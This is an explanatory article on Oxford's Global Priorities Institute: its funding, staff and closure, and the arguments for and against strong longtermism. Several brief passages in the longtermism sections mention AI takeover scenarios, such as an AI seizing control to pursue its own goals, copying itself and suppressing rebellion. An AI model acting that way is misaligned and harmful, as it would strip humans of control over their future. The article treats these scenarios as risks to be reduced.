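# Oxford's Global Priorities Institute: its work on longtermism and AI, 2018–2025

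## The institute: founding, funding, work and closure

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was a research institute at the University of Oxford, open from January 2018 to the end of July 2025. Most of its staff were philosophers. Economists joined in some numbers from 2020, and psychologists later. They all worked on versions of one question: how can people with limited money and time do the most good, if a benefit counts the same whoever receives it? GPI is best known for "The Case for Strong Longtermism", a 2019 working paper in which Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argued that effects on the far future should dominate the most important decisions we face today. GPI also published some of the most detailed objections to that paper and, in its last years, a good deal of work on AI.

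### The ideas behind it

GPI grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways of helping others. Global priorities research is the academic side of that project and studies how limited resources can do the most good, with good understood impartially. Michelle Hutchinson, who handled the practical work of setting GPI up, gave an example of how difficult its questions are in a podcast interview, Wiblin, Hutchinson and Harris's *Michelle Hutchinson hopes to shape the world* (2017). A fair comparison between saving one life from malaria today and averting a pandemic centuries from now has to include the effects that saving the life today will also have centuries from now. The parents may have one fewer child later on, for instance, or the survivor may have children.

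Researchers usually make such comparisons by expected value, the average of an option's possible values, each weighted by its probability. Hutchinson explained the idea with a case that Greaves had written about, in which a supermarket orders 50 new chickens for every 50 it sells. A shopper who gives up buying one chicken has a 1 in 50 chance of preventing an order of 50 birds, and otherwise changes nothing. On average, then, skipping one chicken spares one chicken. The same arithmetic gives a lot of weight to small chances of very large effects, and much of the dispute over longtermism is about whether it should.

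Longtermism is the view that making the long-term future go well is a key moral priority of our time. The argument for it starts from the number of people who could live in the future. Tyler John and MacAskill wrote in a 2020 paper, which the Global Priorities Institute excerpted in its January 2022 annual update, that if our species lasts only as long as a typical one, it has hundreds of thousands of years left, and future people will probably outnumber us by thousands or millions to one. This is why longtermists worry so much about existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another irreversible outcome about as bad, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Such an event would prevent all those future people from living or ruin their prospects.

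### Founding and funding

Several of effective altruism's founders were academics, but by Hutchinson's account they had mostly worked on it outside their academic jobs. She thought this was risky as well as wasteful, and pointed to cryonics and molecular nanotechnology as examples. Both movements drew press attention early and were dismissive of scientists in neighbouring fields, and the cryobiologists and chemists responded by shutting them out. Effective altruists had needed quick answers about where to give and had become well known for them, which could easily annoy people who had spent decades on the same problems. An institute inside a university would do the slower work and expose the movement's ideas to academic criticism.

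In December 2017 the group was still working closely with the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an older Oxford centre that studied threats to humanity's survival, but it planned to separate in January 2018. Greaves became the founding director. She told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Philosopher Hilary Greaves on moral cluelessness, population ethics, probability within a multiverse*, that she had started out in the philosophy of physics. She had spent years on what probability could mean if quantum measurements split the world into branches. By late 2018 she was trying to give a rigorous form to a line of thought common among effective altruists, that anyone who cares about the long-run effects of their actions should work on reducing the risk of extinction. The strong longtermism paper appeared in September 2019.

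MacAskill, a co-founder of the effective altruism movement, was one of GPI's first researchers but never its director. In 2018 he founded a separate body, the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research. The foundation worked closely with GPI until closing in 2024, according to *Forethought Foundation*, a page on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The two are easy to confuse because they had similar names and people in common.

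The start-up money came from three donors. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, contributed over £2 million, according to the University of Oxford's *New Global Priorities Institute opens*. The investor Luke Ding committed over £1 million, which secured the posts of Greaves, MacAskill and the philosopher Andreas Mogensen. Another investor, Shamil Chandaria, committed £1 million.

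Open Philanthropy's first grant to the institute was £2,410,953, including a supplement from August 2019, according to its *Global Priorities Institute* page. Five more funding entries followed. The details below come from the pages of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for most of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends.

| Date | Amount | Term and purpose |
|---|---|---|
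| February 2018 | £2,410,953 ($3,112,969) | Five years: three research fellows, two operations staff, a larger office, visitors and seminars |
| April 2020 | $3,298,715 | More early-career research fellows |
| June 2021 | £2,391,333 ($3,333,997) | Four years, general support |
| August 2022 | £2,005,206 ($2,296,001) | Two years, general support |
| February 2023 | £2,065,000 ($2,506,291) | Operational costs |
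| October 2023 | £2,395,000 ($3,078,461) | Operational costs, in two grants |

The six entries on Open Philanthropy's list, which ends in October 2023, add up to about $17.6 million. The funder's reasons changed over time. It described the first grant as support for effective altruism. According to Good Ventures, the 2021 grant was meant to increase the number of people researching humanity's long-run future. Good Ventures lists the grants from August 2022 onward under global catastrophic risks.

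### Changing what academics work on

GPI's researchers wanted other academics to take up their questions, so the institute spent much of its effort on people outside it. Its own team also grew steadily. Hutchinson had hoped for two or three new researchers a year, and by January 2022 GPI had 15 full-time researchers, many of them postdocs on fixed-term contracts. GPI recruited philosophers more easily than economists. Oxford requires an institute to belong to a faculty, and GPI belonged to Philosophy, but Hutchinson found that economists preferred to be in the economics department. The first two full-time postdocs in economics, Loren Fryxell and Benjamin Tereick, arrived only in autumn 2020.

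Much of the research first appeared in GPI's working paper series, which made manuscripts public before a journal accepted them, if one ever did. In the year to late 2021, GPI's researchers produced seven new working papers on its central topics, and external authors added eight. GPI's closing page marks which authors were staff and which were affiliates based elsewhere, and leaves the rest unmarked. GPI had no collective view, so an author's status matters when citing a paper. The economist Chad Jones of Stanford, who wrote on how to trade economic growth from AI against existential risk, was an affiliate. Richard Pettigrew, who asked in a paper's title whether longtermists should recommend hastening extinction, was neither staff nor affiliate. The staff also disagreed with one another. The same page lists Greaves and MacAskill's case for strong longtermism and David Thorstad's "Mistakes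 in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk", along with one staff paper defending fanaticism (preferring a tiny chance of an enormous benefit to the certainty of a large but finite one) and another defending moderation.

GPI ran 20 academic workshops over its lifetime. Three, held online between December 2020 and June 2021, drew 118 philosophers and 61 economists from other institutions. Senior speakers gave the annual Parfit and Atkinson lectures, held in memory of the philosopher Derek Parfit, whose work shaped the modern debate about future generations, and the economist Tony Atkinson. In the summer, early-career researchers came for several weeks to write a paper in discussion with a member of staff; 26 took part in 2021. In January 2019 GPI announced a predoctoral programme in economics. Such programmes give graduates a research job before they start a doctorate. GPI counted 14 placements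 afterwards, at universities including Berkeley, Stanford, Chicago and MIT.

GPI had trouble telling whether its work had changed academia. In the January 2022 update, its leaders wrote that they knew roughly what they hoped to have helped bring about in fifty years' time, but had no agreed numerical measure of progress and were using crude ones such as the number of papers. They had begun to design a better measure, but put the project on hold when the research manager resigned. They also worried about drifting into writing for other academics on matters of no use to the people who decide where money goes.

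The research agendas were GPI's most direct attempt to influence outside researchers. Its staff wrote them for academics who might want to join or collaborate. The February 2019 version had two parts. The first covered longtermism, which GPI had chosen as its initial focus only at the end of 2018. The second, according to a summary on the economics jobs site INOMICS, covered general problems of setting priorities, which arise whether or not one accepts longtermism.

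In November 2024 GPI replaced this document with three, one each for philosophy, economics and psychology. Psychology had become a separate discipline in GPI's plans, and the new documents gave much more space to AI. Both changes followed a change of director.

### New directors and the closure

Eva Vivalt, an economist on leave from the University of Toronto, succeeded Greaves in 2023. She had spent the early 2010s compiling estimates of the effects of popular aid programmes, such as bed nets, deworming drugs and cash transfers, hoping to name the best one for a given outcome. The results varied too much for that. She argued in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* (2023) that if effects are so hard to predict in a field as well studied as global development, they should be even harder to predict elsewhere. She wanted GPI to keep working on decisions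 under uncertainty and to do more empirical economics, since its economists had mostly done theory. She also planned to expand into psychology and to see whether GPI had anything useful to add on AI, which she thought could matter a great deal in the near future.

A reader of the November 2024 agendas asked publicly whether their broader scope was related to funding. Vivalt attributed it to a broader team, including a few hires in AI and psychology, and to the wish to write something useful to researchers elsewhere. She expected most of GPI's influence to come through that outside network, with only small teams in economics and psychology at Oxford. In 2017, Hutchinson had similarly thought that GPI might do better to help other universities start centres than to become very large itself.

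In the same reply Vivalt wrote that she had resigned for personal reasons and that Adam Bales, a philosopher at GPI who worked on risks from AI, would be acting director. She agreed that funding had become tighter and that this affected some decisions at the margin, but she called the reader's picture misleading and was worried about gossip. She pointed out that Open Philanthropy was not the only funder, and that the dates on its website did not show when GPI had applied for or received money, or how many years a grant would cover. She said GPI had decided to run its fellowship programme for doctoral students less often mainly because it took up so much of the researchers' time, and that saving money was a side benefit.

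GPI closed at the end of July 2025, eight months after it published the new agendas. It gave no reason on its closing page, and neither the university, the philosophy faculty nor former staff appear to have published one. A shortage of money would fit Vivalt's remark and the end of the grant list in October 2023, but this is a guess, and her warning about how to read that list applies here too.

The reasons given for FHI's closure may not explain GPI's. FHI had closed fifteen months earlier, after 19 years, as Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. In a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*, FHI described growing administrative trouble with the Faculty of Philosophy, which it said froze its fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. FHI closed on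 16 April 2024. Its founder, Nick Bostrom, complained of a pressure to conform, and a former senior researcher, Anders Sandberg, blamed the faculty's bureaucracy for slowly suffocating it, as the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell reported.

GPI belonged to the same faculty as FHI and from 2021 worked in the same building, Trajan House. But while FHI could not hire, GPI took on Hayden Wilkinson in August 2021, Bales in October and Timothy Williamson in January 2022, and then brought in a director from outside Oxford. It also kept raising money, and Open Philanthropy records that part of the October 2023 funding came through the university. This does not rule out a later dispute between GPI and the faculty, but it means the freeze on FHI is not evidence of one.

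### What continued

The largest project GPI left unfinished, the book *Essays on Longtermism*, came out in September 2025, two months after the institute closed. Greaves, Jacob Barrett and Thorstad edited it, and Oxford University Press published it and made it free to read online. GPI had been preparing the book since at least 2021, when it had promises of 33 chapters, 29 of them from authors outside the institute. It contains the final version of "The Case for Strong Longtermism", six years after the working paper. Thorstad is among that paper's most persistent critics.

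Some of the research has moved to the London School of Economics, where Mogensen now leads a new Global Priorities Research Group. The group's stated mission, philosophical research that helps to identify the world's most pressing problems and choose among them, is close to GPI's, but LSE does not present the group as GPI's successor. In autumn 2026 the group advertised two four-year postdoctoral posts, ideally starting in September 2027, and LSE's *Research Officers for the Global Priorities Research Group (GPRG)* lists the ability to work on transformative AI as desirable but not essential. LSE is hosting a first London Workshop on Global Priorities Research in December 2026. The speakers listed in PhilEvents' *1st London Workshop on Global Priorities Research* include Greaves, who is still at Oxford, and Christian Tarsney, another former GPI philosopher, now at the University of Toronto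 Scarborough. MacAskill went to Forethought Research, an organisation he co-founded that is separate from his earlier foundation.

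## The case for strong longtermism, step by step

Strong longtermism consists of a claim about value, called axiological strong longtermism, followed by a claim about duty. All the numerical estimates concern the claim about value. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) limit this claim to the most important decisions people face today. They argue that in these decisions an option can be near-best overall only if it is also near-best for the far future, and that any such option does much more good in the far future than in the near future. The far future starts at some distant date, for example 100 years after the decision.

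"Near-best" means close to the largest benefit available, measured against a baseline where the money is wasted. The benefits are expected benefits, given what people know when they choose. The argument covers how a society or a donor should spend money when any cause is allowed, and which career a person should choose.

Both clauses follow from one simpler comparison. Suppose the best project for the far future is worth 1,000 and harms nobody in the near term, while the best project for the near future is worth 1. An option within 10% of the best overall has to be worth at least 900. At most 1 of that can come from the near future, so at least 899 comes from the far future. That is nearly all of the option's value, and it is also close to the 1,000 that the far future has to offer. (This last step leaves out options that do net harm in the near term, since a ruthless one might do even more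 for the far future.)

Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets as their near-term benchmark. Bednets save a life from malaria for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They acknowledge that some speculative project might do better, and they leave out farm animals to avoid comparing species. For most of the margins they go on to claim, a near-term project would have to be hundreds or thousands of times better than bednets to change the conclusion.

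### How many people are still to come

Our species' track record suggests that humanity would last at least another 87,000 years if only natural causes could end it. Mammal species typically last between half a million and six million years, and Earth should stay habitable for about a billion. The argument uses the expected number of future people, which a small chance of a very large population can raise far more than a high chance of extinction lowers it. A 50% chance that nobody comes after us only halves the expected number. If the baseline is 10 billion people per century for a million years, adding a 1% chance of a trillion per century for 100 million years multiplies it by about 100.

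The scenarios come from the researcher Toby Newberry. If people stay on Earth for about as long as a mammal species lasts, there will be 10,000 centuries with 10 billion lives in each, or 10¹⁴ lives. Settling the solar system gives 10²⁷ lives. Settling the Milky Way gives 10³⁶, or 10⁴⁵ if minds can run on computers. The largest scenario far outweighs the others in any average across them. Even a 0.01% chance of filling the Milky Way with biological humans adds 10³² expected lives.

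Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future lives is at least 10²⁴, and they use this as their main estimate. But they have some sympathy with readers who don't want the whole case to depend on tiny chances of science-fiction scenarios, so they also do the calculations with two much smaller numbers. Their low estimate, 10¹⁸, is based on a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the solar system and no chance of anything bigger. Their restricted estimate, 10¹⁴, excludes both space settlement and digital minds, but is still based on humanity lasting a million years.

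### Why effects might last

A huge future supports the argument only if people can affect it. The effects of most actions become harder to predict with time, and if their expected size shrinks fast enough, near-term effects matter more. This is called the washing-out problem, and Greaves and MacAskill accept that longtermism fails for some decisions because of it.

Greaves and MacAskill get around this problem by looking for persistent states, conditions that last extremely long once the world is in them. If the world could soon end up in either of two such states, and one is much better than the other, then anything we do now to shift the odds between them keeps its expected effect for as long as the states last. Human extinction is the obvious example, since we would not evolve a second time. They also count survival as persistent, because they expect humanity to last a long time if nothing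 kills it off early. A world controlled by a superintelligent AI could be another persistent state, because the AI would not age, could copy itself and could watch for rebellion.

### The sums

Greaves and MacAskill estimate a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century that is at least as bad as extinction. They also estimate that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would eliminate 1% of that risk, lowering the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. A hundred dollars is a ten-millionth of $1 billion, so each $100 lowers the probability by one in a trillion (10⁻¹²). Multiplying that by the number of future lives gives the top row of this table.

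| Expected lives saved per $100 | Main estimate (10²⁴) | Low estimate (10¹⁸) | Restricted estimate (10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Further asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bednets, near-term lives only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

*The Case for Strong Longtermism* puts the chance that a pandemic wipes us out in the next 100 years at 1 in 22,000, and assumes that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut this risk by a hundredth. For asteroids, $1.2 billion would find almost every remaining undetected object wider than 10 kilometres. The chance of an object that size hitting Earth in the next century is about 1 in 150 million. The paper assumes that such an impact would have a 1% chance of killing everyone, and that a warning would reduce that chance by a twentieth.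 Thornley calculates in *Summary*, GPI's short version of the paper, that spending the $1.2 billion would lower the risk of extinction by only 1 in 300 billion.

All three projects beat bednets on the main and low estimates, but only AI does on the restricted estimate. Pandemic preparedness falls short by a margin that is tiny compared with the uncertainty in its inputs. Published estimates of the risk range from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. NASA's original asteroid survey, which had cost $71 million by 2012, would also have beaten bednets, at 0.05 lives per $100, but that opportunity has gone.

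Greaves and MacAskill say their case holds even on the restricted estimate. This claim depends on the AI row, but they also say there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on how cost-effective AI safety work is. Asteroid detection, which has the best evidence, falls short by a factor of nearly a thousand on this estimate.

The 0.1% guess about AI looks cautious next to a 2018 survey of 352 AI researchers, whose median answer was 5%. The 1% guess is the paper's own and has no data behind it. The argument also relies on the field being neglected. According to the paper, Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation with AI risk as a key focus in 2020, and it spent less than $30 million a year on it. The survey and the spending figure are both old now, and the age of the spending figure matters more, because early money in a neglected field usually does the most good. If total spending has grown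 tenfold since then and the value of an extra dollar has fallen in proportion, the restricted estimate would be 10 lives per $100 instead of 100, which is still 400 times the bednet figure.

To reverse the result, the product of the two guesses has to be too high by a factor of 4,000. Greaves and MacAskill give an example of such a reversal, in which the risk is 0.001% and $1 billion averts only 0.001% of it, so $100 saves 0.001 lives. They call this combination unreasonable. That seems fair for the risk, given the survey, but less fair for the effect of the money, because nobody has a track record of averting AI catastrophes, and some safety work may be useless or even do harm.

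They also offer a fallback argument for people who distrust all three calculations. A society could pay for research into which long-term projects work, or put money in a fund and wait for a good opportunity. To show that nobody can predictably improve the far future, a critic would have to show that research and waiting are hopeless too. This makes the argument harder to refute, but it also makes the benefits even harder to measure.

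### If extinction is not bad in itself

The estimates so far depend on counting it as an enormous loss if future people never exist, which many philosophers dispute. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can only be worse if it is worse for someone, and people who never exist cannot be worse off. Someone who holds this view can still want to prevent extinction for the sake of people alive today, but would not count the trillions of future lives that extinction would prevent. That removes most of the case for asteroid and pandemic work.

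AI is different because a catastrophe might leave a large population behind. Greaves and MacAskill describe two ways this could happen. In one, an AI system takes over to pursue its own goals, then spreads through space with a vast workforce. In the other, a dictator uses AI to dominate the world and, before dying, hands power to an AI system with the same ideology. Enormous numbers of beings exist either way, but we can change how well their lives go. Improving those lives is good on nearly any view, including the view that the future will be bad on balance and so isn't worth prolonging.

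The workforce in these scenarios might consist almost entirely of AIs, whose welfare counts only if AIs can have any. The restricted estimate rules out digital minds, so anyone who combines it with a person-affecting view has to treat a takeover that kills everybody as one more kind of extinction. They can then count only the futures where humans live on under permanent bad rule, and Greaves and MacAskill give no separate probability for those. The figure of 100 lives per $100 must therefore be too high for anyone with this combination of views, though it isn't clear by how much.

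### Why a benefit must not count less because it is later

The argument also needs a zero rate of pure time preference. Pure time preference means giving a benefit less weight just because it comes later, apart from any doubt about whether it will come. Greaves and MacAskill call the zero rate near-essential.

Suppose benefits lose 1% of their weight each year and the population stays constant forever. The infinite future then counts for about as much as 100 years at full weight, and 37% of that total comes after the first century. With 10 billion lives per century, everything after year 100 counts for about 3.7 billion lives. Spending $100 to cut risk by one in a trillion is then worth about 0.004 lives, far fewer than the same money would save through bednets.

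Almost all moral philosophers accept the zero rate. Economists are more divided. In a survey of discounting experts that Greaves and MacAskill cite, 38% agreed with it. The argument is less sensitive to some other changes. Risk aversion, for instance, probably strengthens the case, since all three projects insure against disaster.

### From value to duty

An option can be the best one without anyone being obliged to choose it. Giving away 90% of your income might do the most good, but few people think you must. Greaves and MacAskill get from value to duty by what they call the stakes-sensitivity argument:

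1. When a great deal is at stake, no serious moral constraint stands in the way and the personal cost is comparatively minor, you ought to choose a near-best option.
2. The most important decisions people face today are like this.
3. So in those decisions you ought to choose a near-best option, and by the claim about value this means one that is near-best for the far future.

You can accept the first premise without being a utilitarian. Most people reject Kant's view that you may not lie even to save a friend's life, and most accept that a war can override your ordinary right to enjoy luxuries or stay safely at home. The premise is also compatible with absolute rules, such as never torturing anyone.

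The second premise is easier to accept when a donor is choosing where to give a fixed amount than when the donor is deciding how much to give in total. Greaves and MacAskill accept that there may be a limit to the sacrifice morality can demand, but think that rich countries and most people in them are nowhere near it. On violating rights, they say the good that came of the French Revolution could not justify the guillotine, because constraints that serious are close to absolute and because there is almost always another way to get a similar long-term benefit. The second reason is a claim about history, and it doesn't address the rare case where no other way exists.

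The philosopher Emma Curran, then at Cambridge, challenged the step from what does the most good to what we must do in a GPI working paper, *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk* (2022). She grants that long-term projects do the most expected good, but denies that this settles our duty, since many people reject the idea that small benefits to many can add up to outweigh a large benefit to one. On this view, you should stop a train before it runs a man over, however many passengers would be late.

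Her test case is a philanthropist called Arthur, who can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI safety research. The research would halve a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that kills all 100 million people in a country, so it would save 50 lives in expectation, compared with ten for the treatment. But it would improve each person's chance of survival by only one in two million, while the treatment would save each patient's life. She argues that such small claims should not compete with the patients' claims, using the example of a man who could save a choking child by crossing a road, at a tiny risk of being hit by a car. He clearly has to cross, so his tiny risk of death carries too little weight to compete with the child's near-certain death.

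Curran argues that Arthur cannot defend his donation by considering how many people will actually die instead of each person's chances. If the 100 million risks were independent, about 50 more people would die without the research, and Arthur could tell the patients so. But in an AI catastrophe either everyone dies or nobody does, so his donation will almost certainly save no one, and he cannot claim that it will prevent 50 deaths.

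Greaves and MacAskill had already answered the general form of this objection. A British man deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, or a voter on election day, can do very little for any particular person, yet some people in such positions have a duty to act. If tiny benefits never added up, they would have no such duty. But a footnote concedes that none of these examples involves giving up the chance to save many identified people, as Arthur must. Their reply therefore works against someone who never adds up small benefits, but it doesn't answer Curran's case. Curran acknowledges that her own reasoning also seems to forbid spending on protection against natural disasters, and she suspects that no moral theory can both stop the train and allow us to deal with catastrophic risks.

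### From the draft to the book

Greaves and MacAskill were blunter in the 2019 draft of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They wrote that in evaluating actions we can often "simply ignore" all effects in the first 100 or even 1,000 years, at least to begin with. Short-run effects would do little more than break ties. They also applied the claim to "a wide class of decision situations" and used a figure of 10¹⁵ future people.

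In late 2020 Vaden Masrani wrote a long attack on the draft from within the effective altruism debate. He read it as permanent permission to neglect or even mistreat people alive now, since there will always be a next thousand years. He also objected to comparing bednet figures, which come from careful measurement, with AI figures the authors had made up. He argued that with enough freedom to choose the numbers, you could justify taking money away from any charity. His more technical claim was that the expected size of the future is undefined, because there are infinitely many possible futures and no privileged way to say what share of them contains a catastrophe.

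The technical claim would also rule out assigning probabilities to what happens tomorrow, which could go in infinitely many ways, yet insurers put probabilities on fires. Masrani's case for favouring the present fails to justify pure time preference. He says that tomorrow may never arrive, but the probabilities already account for that uncertainty. The complaint about made-up numbers is much stronger. Greaves and MacAskill later expressed some sympathy with it, and they list the cost-effectiveness figures among the weakest points of their case, along with cluelessness and fanaticism.

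The 2021 version of "The Case for Strong Longtermism" dropped the earlier draft's suggestion that effects in the first thousand years could often be ignored at first and treated as little more than tie-breakers. It limited its claims to the most important decisions, compared projects that do no net harm in the near term, and added that near-term benefits are not small in absolute terms. These changes address the worst implications Masrani saw in the draft. The method changed less than the tone, because Greaves and MacAskill still say that you can find the near-best options by looking first at far-future effects alone. The version in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, keeps both the claim about value and the claim about duty.

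### Minimal and expansive longtermism

Greaves and Tarsney (2023) say in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard argument, even if it works, supports much less than many longtermists believe. It supports minimal longtermism, the view that philanthropists, people choosing careers and some policymakers should put significantly more resources into reducing existential risks from technology. That might take less than 2% of world GDP.

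Expansive longtermism is the stronger view that there are many different ways to improve the far future, that far-future effects should decide nearly every choice anyone makes, and that both claims would hold even if more than half of world GDP already went to the far future. Even the choice of breakfast might matter, because a nutritious one makes you more productive, which slightly raises economic growth, and growth may slightly change humanity's long-run prospects. Greaves and Tarsney find this reasoning suggestive but inconclusive. Outside technological risk, they think the most promising projects are investing money for later philanthropists and settling space.

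In their calculation, the best budget for reducing existential risk depends heavily on how much good an extra dollar does. They assume that the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to the total spent, and that the world now spends 0.001% of GDP on existential risk. The best budget is under 1% of GDP if an extra dollar spent this way does 10 times as much good as giving it to someone in extreme poverty, and about 71% if it does 10,000 times as much.

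The restricted AI estimate gives a ratio of 4,000 (100 lives against 0.025). If you treat bednets and cash for the very poor as equally good, the same formula gives a best budget of half of world GDP. Taken at face value, even the most cautious AI figure supports far more than minimal longtermism. But Greaves and MacAskill say they aren't sure whether strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent 10% of its GDP on the best long-term projects.

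## Objections from the institute's own researchers and working papers

Greaves and MacAskill estimate cost-effectiveness by multiplying a small cut in risk by the number of future people. David Thorstad, then a philosopher at GPI, pointed out that these two quantities depend on each other. If extinction is likely in every century, humanity probably doesn't have many centuries left. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he argued that high risk can make protecting humanity less valuable, the opposite of what most longtermists had assumed.

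### When the risk returns every century

Suppose each century that humanity survives is worth v, and each carries the same risk of extinction, r. We get through this century with probability 1 − r, through the next one as well with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the entire future is worth only 4v, or four centuries.

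A project that removes a fraction f of this century's risk r, without changing the risk in later centuries, raises our chance of surviving the century by fr. Surviving is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for all later ones, or v/r in total. The gain is therefore fr × v/r = fv, since r cancels.

If the risk r is 20% and the project cuts it by f = 10%, the chance of survival rises by 2 percentage points. Survival is worth five centuries, so the gain is a tenth of a century's value. Cutting a 2% risk by 10% gains the same amount, because survival is then worth ten times as much but the project raises the chance of it by only a tenth as much.

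Thorstad tried several changes to the model that might make the value of reducing risk large again. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in every century, forever, gains only five-ninths of a century. If the value of a century grows with the cube of the time elapsed, as it might if people spread through space in all directions, the original one-century project gains about 60 centuries. Growth helps far more when the risk is low. With cubic growth and a 2% risk, the same project gains over 70,000 centuries.

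This result limits the gain, but it doesn't show that bednets are a better buy. Greaves and MacAskill guess that $100 removes a billionth of the risk from AI. If AI accounted for all of a constant 20% risk, with 10 billion lives per century, $100 would be worth ten lives, or 400 times the bednet figure. If AI contributes only 0.1 percentage points of that 20%, which is their cautious estimate, $100 is worth 0.05 lives. That is about twice the bednet figure, a difference well within the error of the guesses.

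### The time of perils

Reducing the risk gains much more if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% this century but only 0.1% in every later one, surviving this century is worth 1,000 centuries, and the same 2-point improvement gains 20 centuries instead of a tenth of one. The "time of perils", a phrase that goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan, is the hypothesis that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if we survive the next few centuries.

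The table gives the gain, in centuries, from cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth. The first column of results follows from Thorstad's formula, and he calculated the others himself.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3 | 0.1 |

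Heavy spending on reducing existential risk makes sense only if the period of danger is short and the risk afterwards is close to zero. Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense for them to spend heavily on staying alive, but if it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do and should make their remaining days happy.

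David Thorstad doubts that the danger is temporary. People who think existential risk is high usually blame new technology, and future technology will be more powerful still, so risk seems likely to rise. Toby Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, for instance by becoming more united. But Thorstad points out that China and India each already contain more than 15% of the world's people. Uniting the world would multiply the number of people either government considers by less than seven, and risk would have to fall by a much larger factor than that.

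Settling other planets would protect us against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes at 1 in 10,000 per century, compared with 1 in 6 for total existential risk. A few colonists on Mars would hardly stop a hostile superintelligence that had taken over Earth. Colonies many light years apart might be safe from one another, but they are millennia away. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a reply to Thorstad, also suspects that humanity is doomed in the long run without "a real game-changer".

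Thorstad acknowledges in a footnote that he leaves out the possibility that AI itself might end the time of perils, by putting civilisation under the control of a single system able to manage every other risk, because it raises too many questions for one paper. This is a large gap, since the possibility is close to the AI scenarios in Greaves and MacAskill's own argument. He therefore doesn't address one of the main reasons someone might have for expecting risk to fall.

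### Safety as a luxury

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) provides the strongest support for the hypothesis from GPI's economics. It treats safety as a luxury that societies buy more of as they get richer. In its model, a society with technology level A chooses x, the share of its possible consumption that it actually takes, and gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning risky production methods or paying for pandemic detection. The annual risk of catastrophe is proportional to A^α x^β, so it rises with technology and falls when people give up consumption.

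In a poor society, extra consumption matters a great deal, so x stays at 1 and risk rises as technology improves. In a rich society, extra consumption adds little to people's lives, while a catastrophe would destroy much more. People then give up a growing share of what they could consume, so risk falls even though their consumption still rises. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some have claimed that pollution follows one as countries develop.

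Long-term survival is possible only if two conditions hold. β must exceed α, meaning a society could lower its risk by freezing consumption and putting every gain from new technology into safety. The value of extra consumption must also shrink quickly enough as people get richer. With conventional economic values for growth and preferences, and a current risk of 0.1% a year, Trammell and Aschenbrenner get a 65% chance that humanity never destroys itself. A sudden jump equal to ten years of technological progress raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity skips ten risky years. Permanent stagnation makes catastrophe certain, because the risk never goes away. In a December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high.

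Thorstad had criticised Aschenbrenner's 2020 draft for treating consumption as the source of risk, when the feared dangers come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 model avoids this problem because technology raises the risk directly. Thorstad's other objections still apply. He argued that safety research can be dangerous, since a device for deflecting asteroids could also steer one towards Earth, and that governments underspend on protection that benefits the whole world. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that safety spending works and that a planner chooses the right amount, though they accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their conclusion. They also find that faster growth may raise or lower the total risk when the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than from having them.

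Their time of perils is also long. With the values in their simulation, risk eventually falls by only 0.4% a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. Humanity has a good chance of surviving it mainly because the yearly risk starts fairly low.

### Disputed sums

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad criticised published estimates, including Nick Bostrom's claim that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. Bostrom assumed that a billion people could live on Earth for another billion years. But for humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century has to be below two in a million. The seemingly tiny reduction therefore requires risk to be about 100,000 times lower than many longtermists think it is now, and future generations, whom we can't control, would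 have to keep it that low.

Thorstad also objected that estimates for a single risk often ignore all the others, even though someone saved from a pandemic can still die in a nuclear war. The biosecurity estimates that Greaves and MacAskill used came from a study with several models, one of which gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Assuming a total risk of 20% per century, Thorstad gets $7,100 to $20,000. If the spending lowers the pandemic risk only in this century, the cost rises to $35,000 to $100,000, compared with roughly $100 for the best global health work. With the same one-century effect and a total risk of 1% per century, the cost is still $1,800 to $5,000.

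The third alleged mistake is to treat the number of people a planet could support as the number who will live there. Birth rates are falling almost everywhere. Thorstad cites demographers who expect that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if rates settle at 1.66 children per woman. With 30 billion future lives, Greaves and MacAskill's restricted AI estimate would fall from 100 lives per $100 to 0.03, about the same as for bednets.

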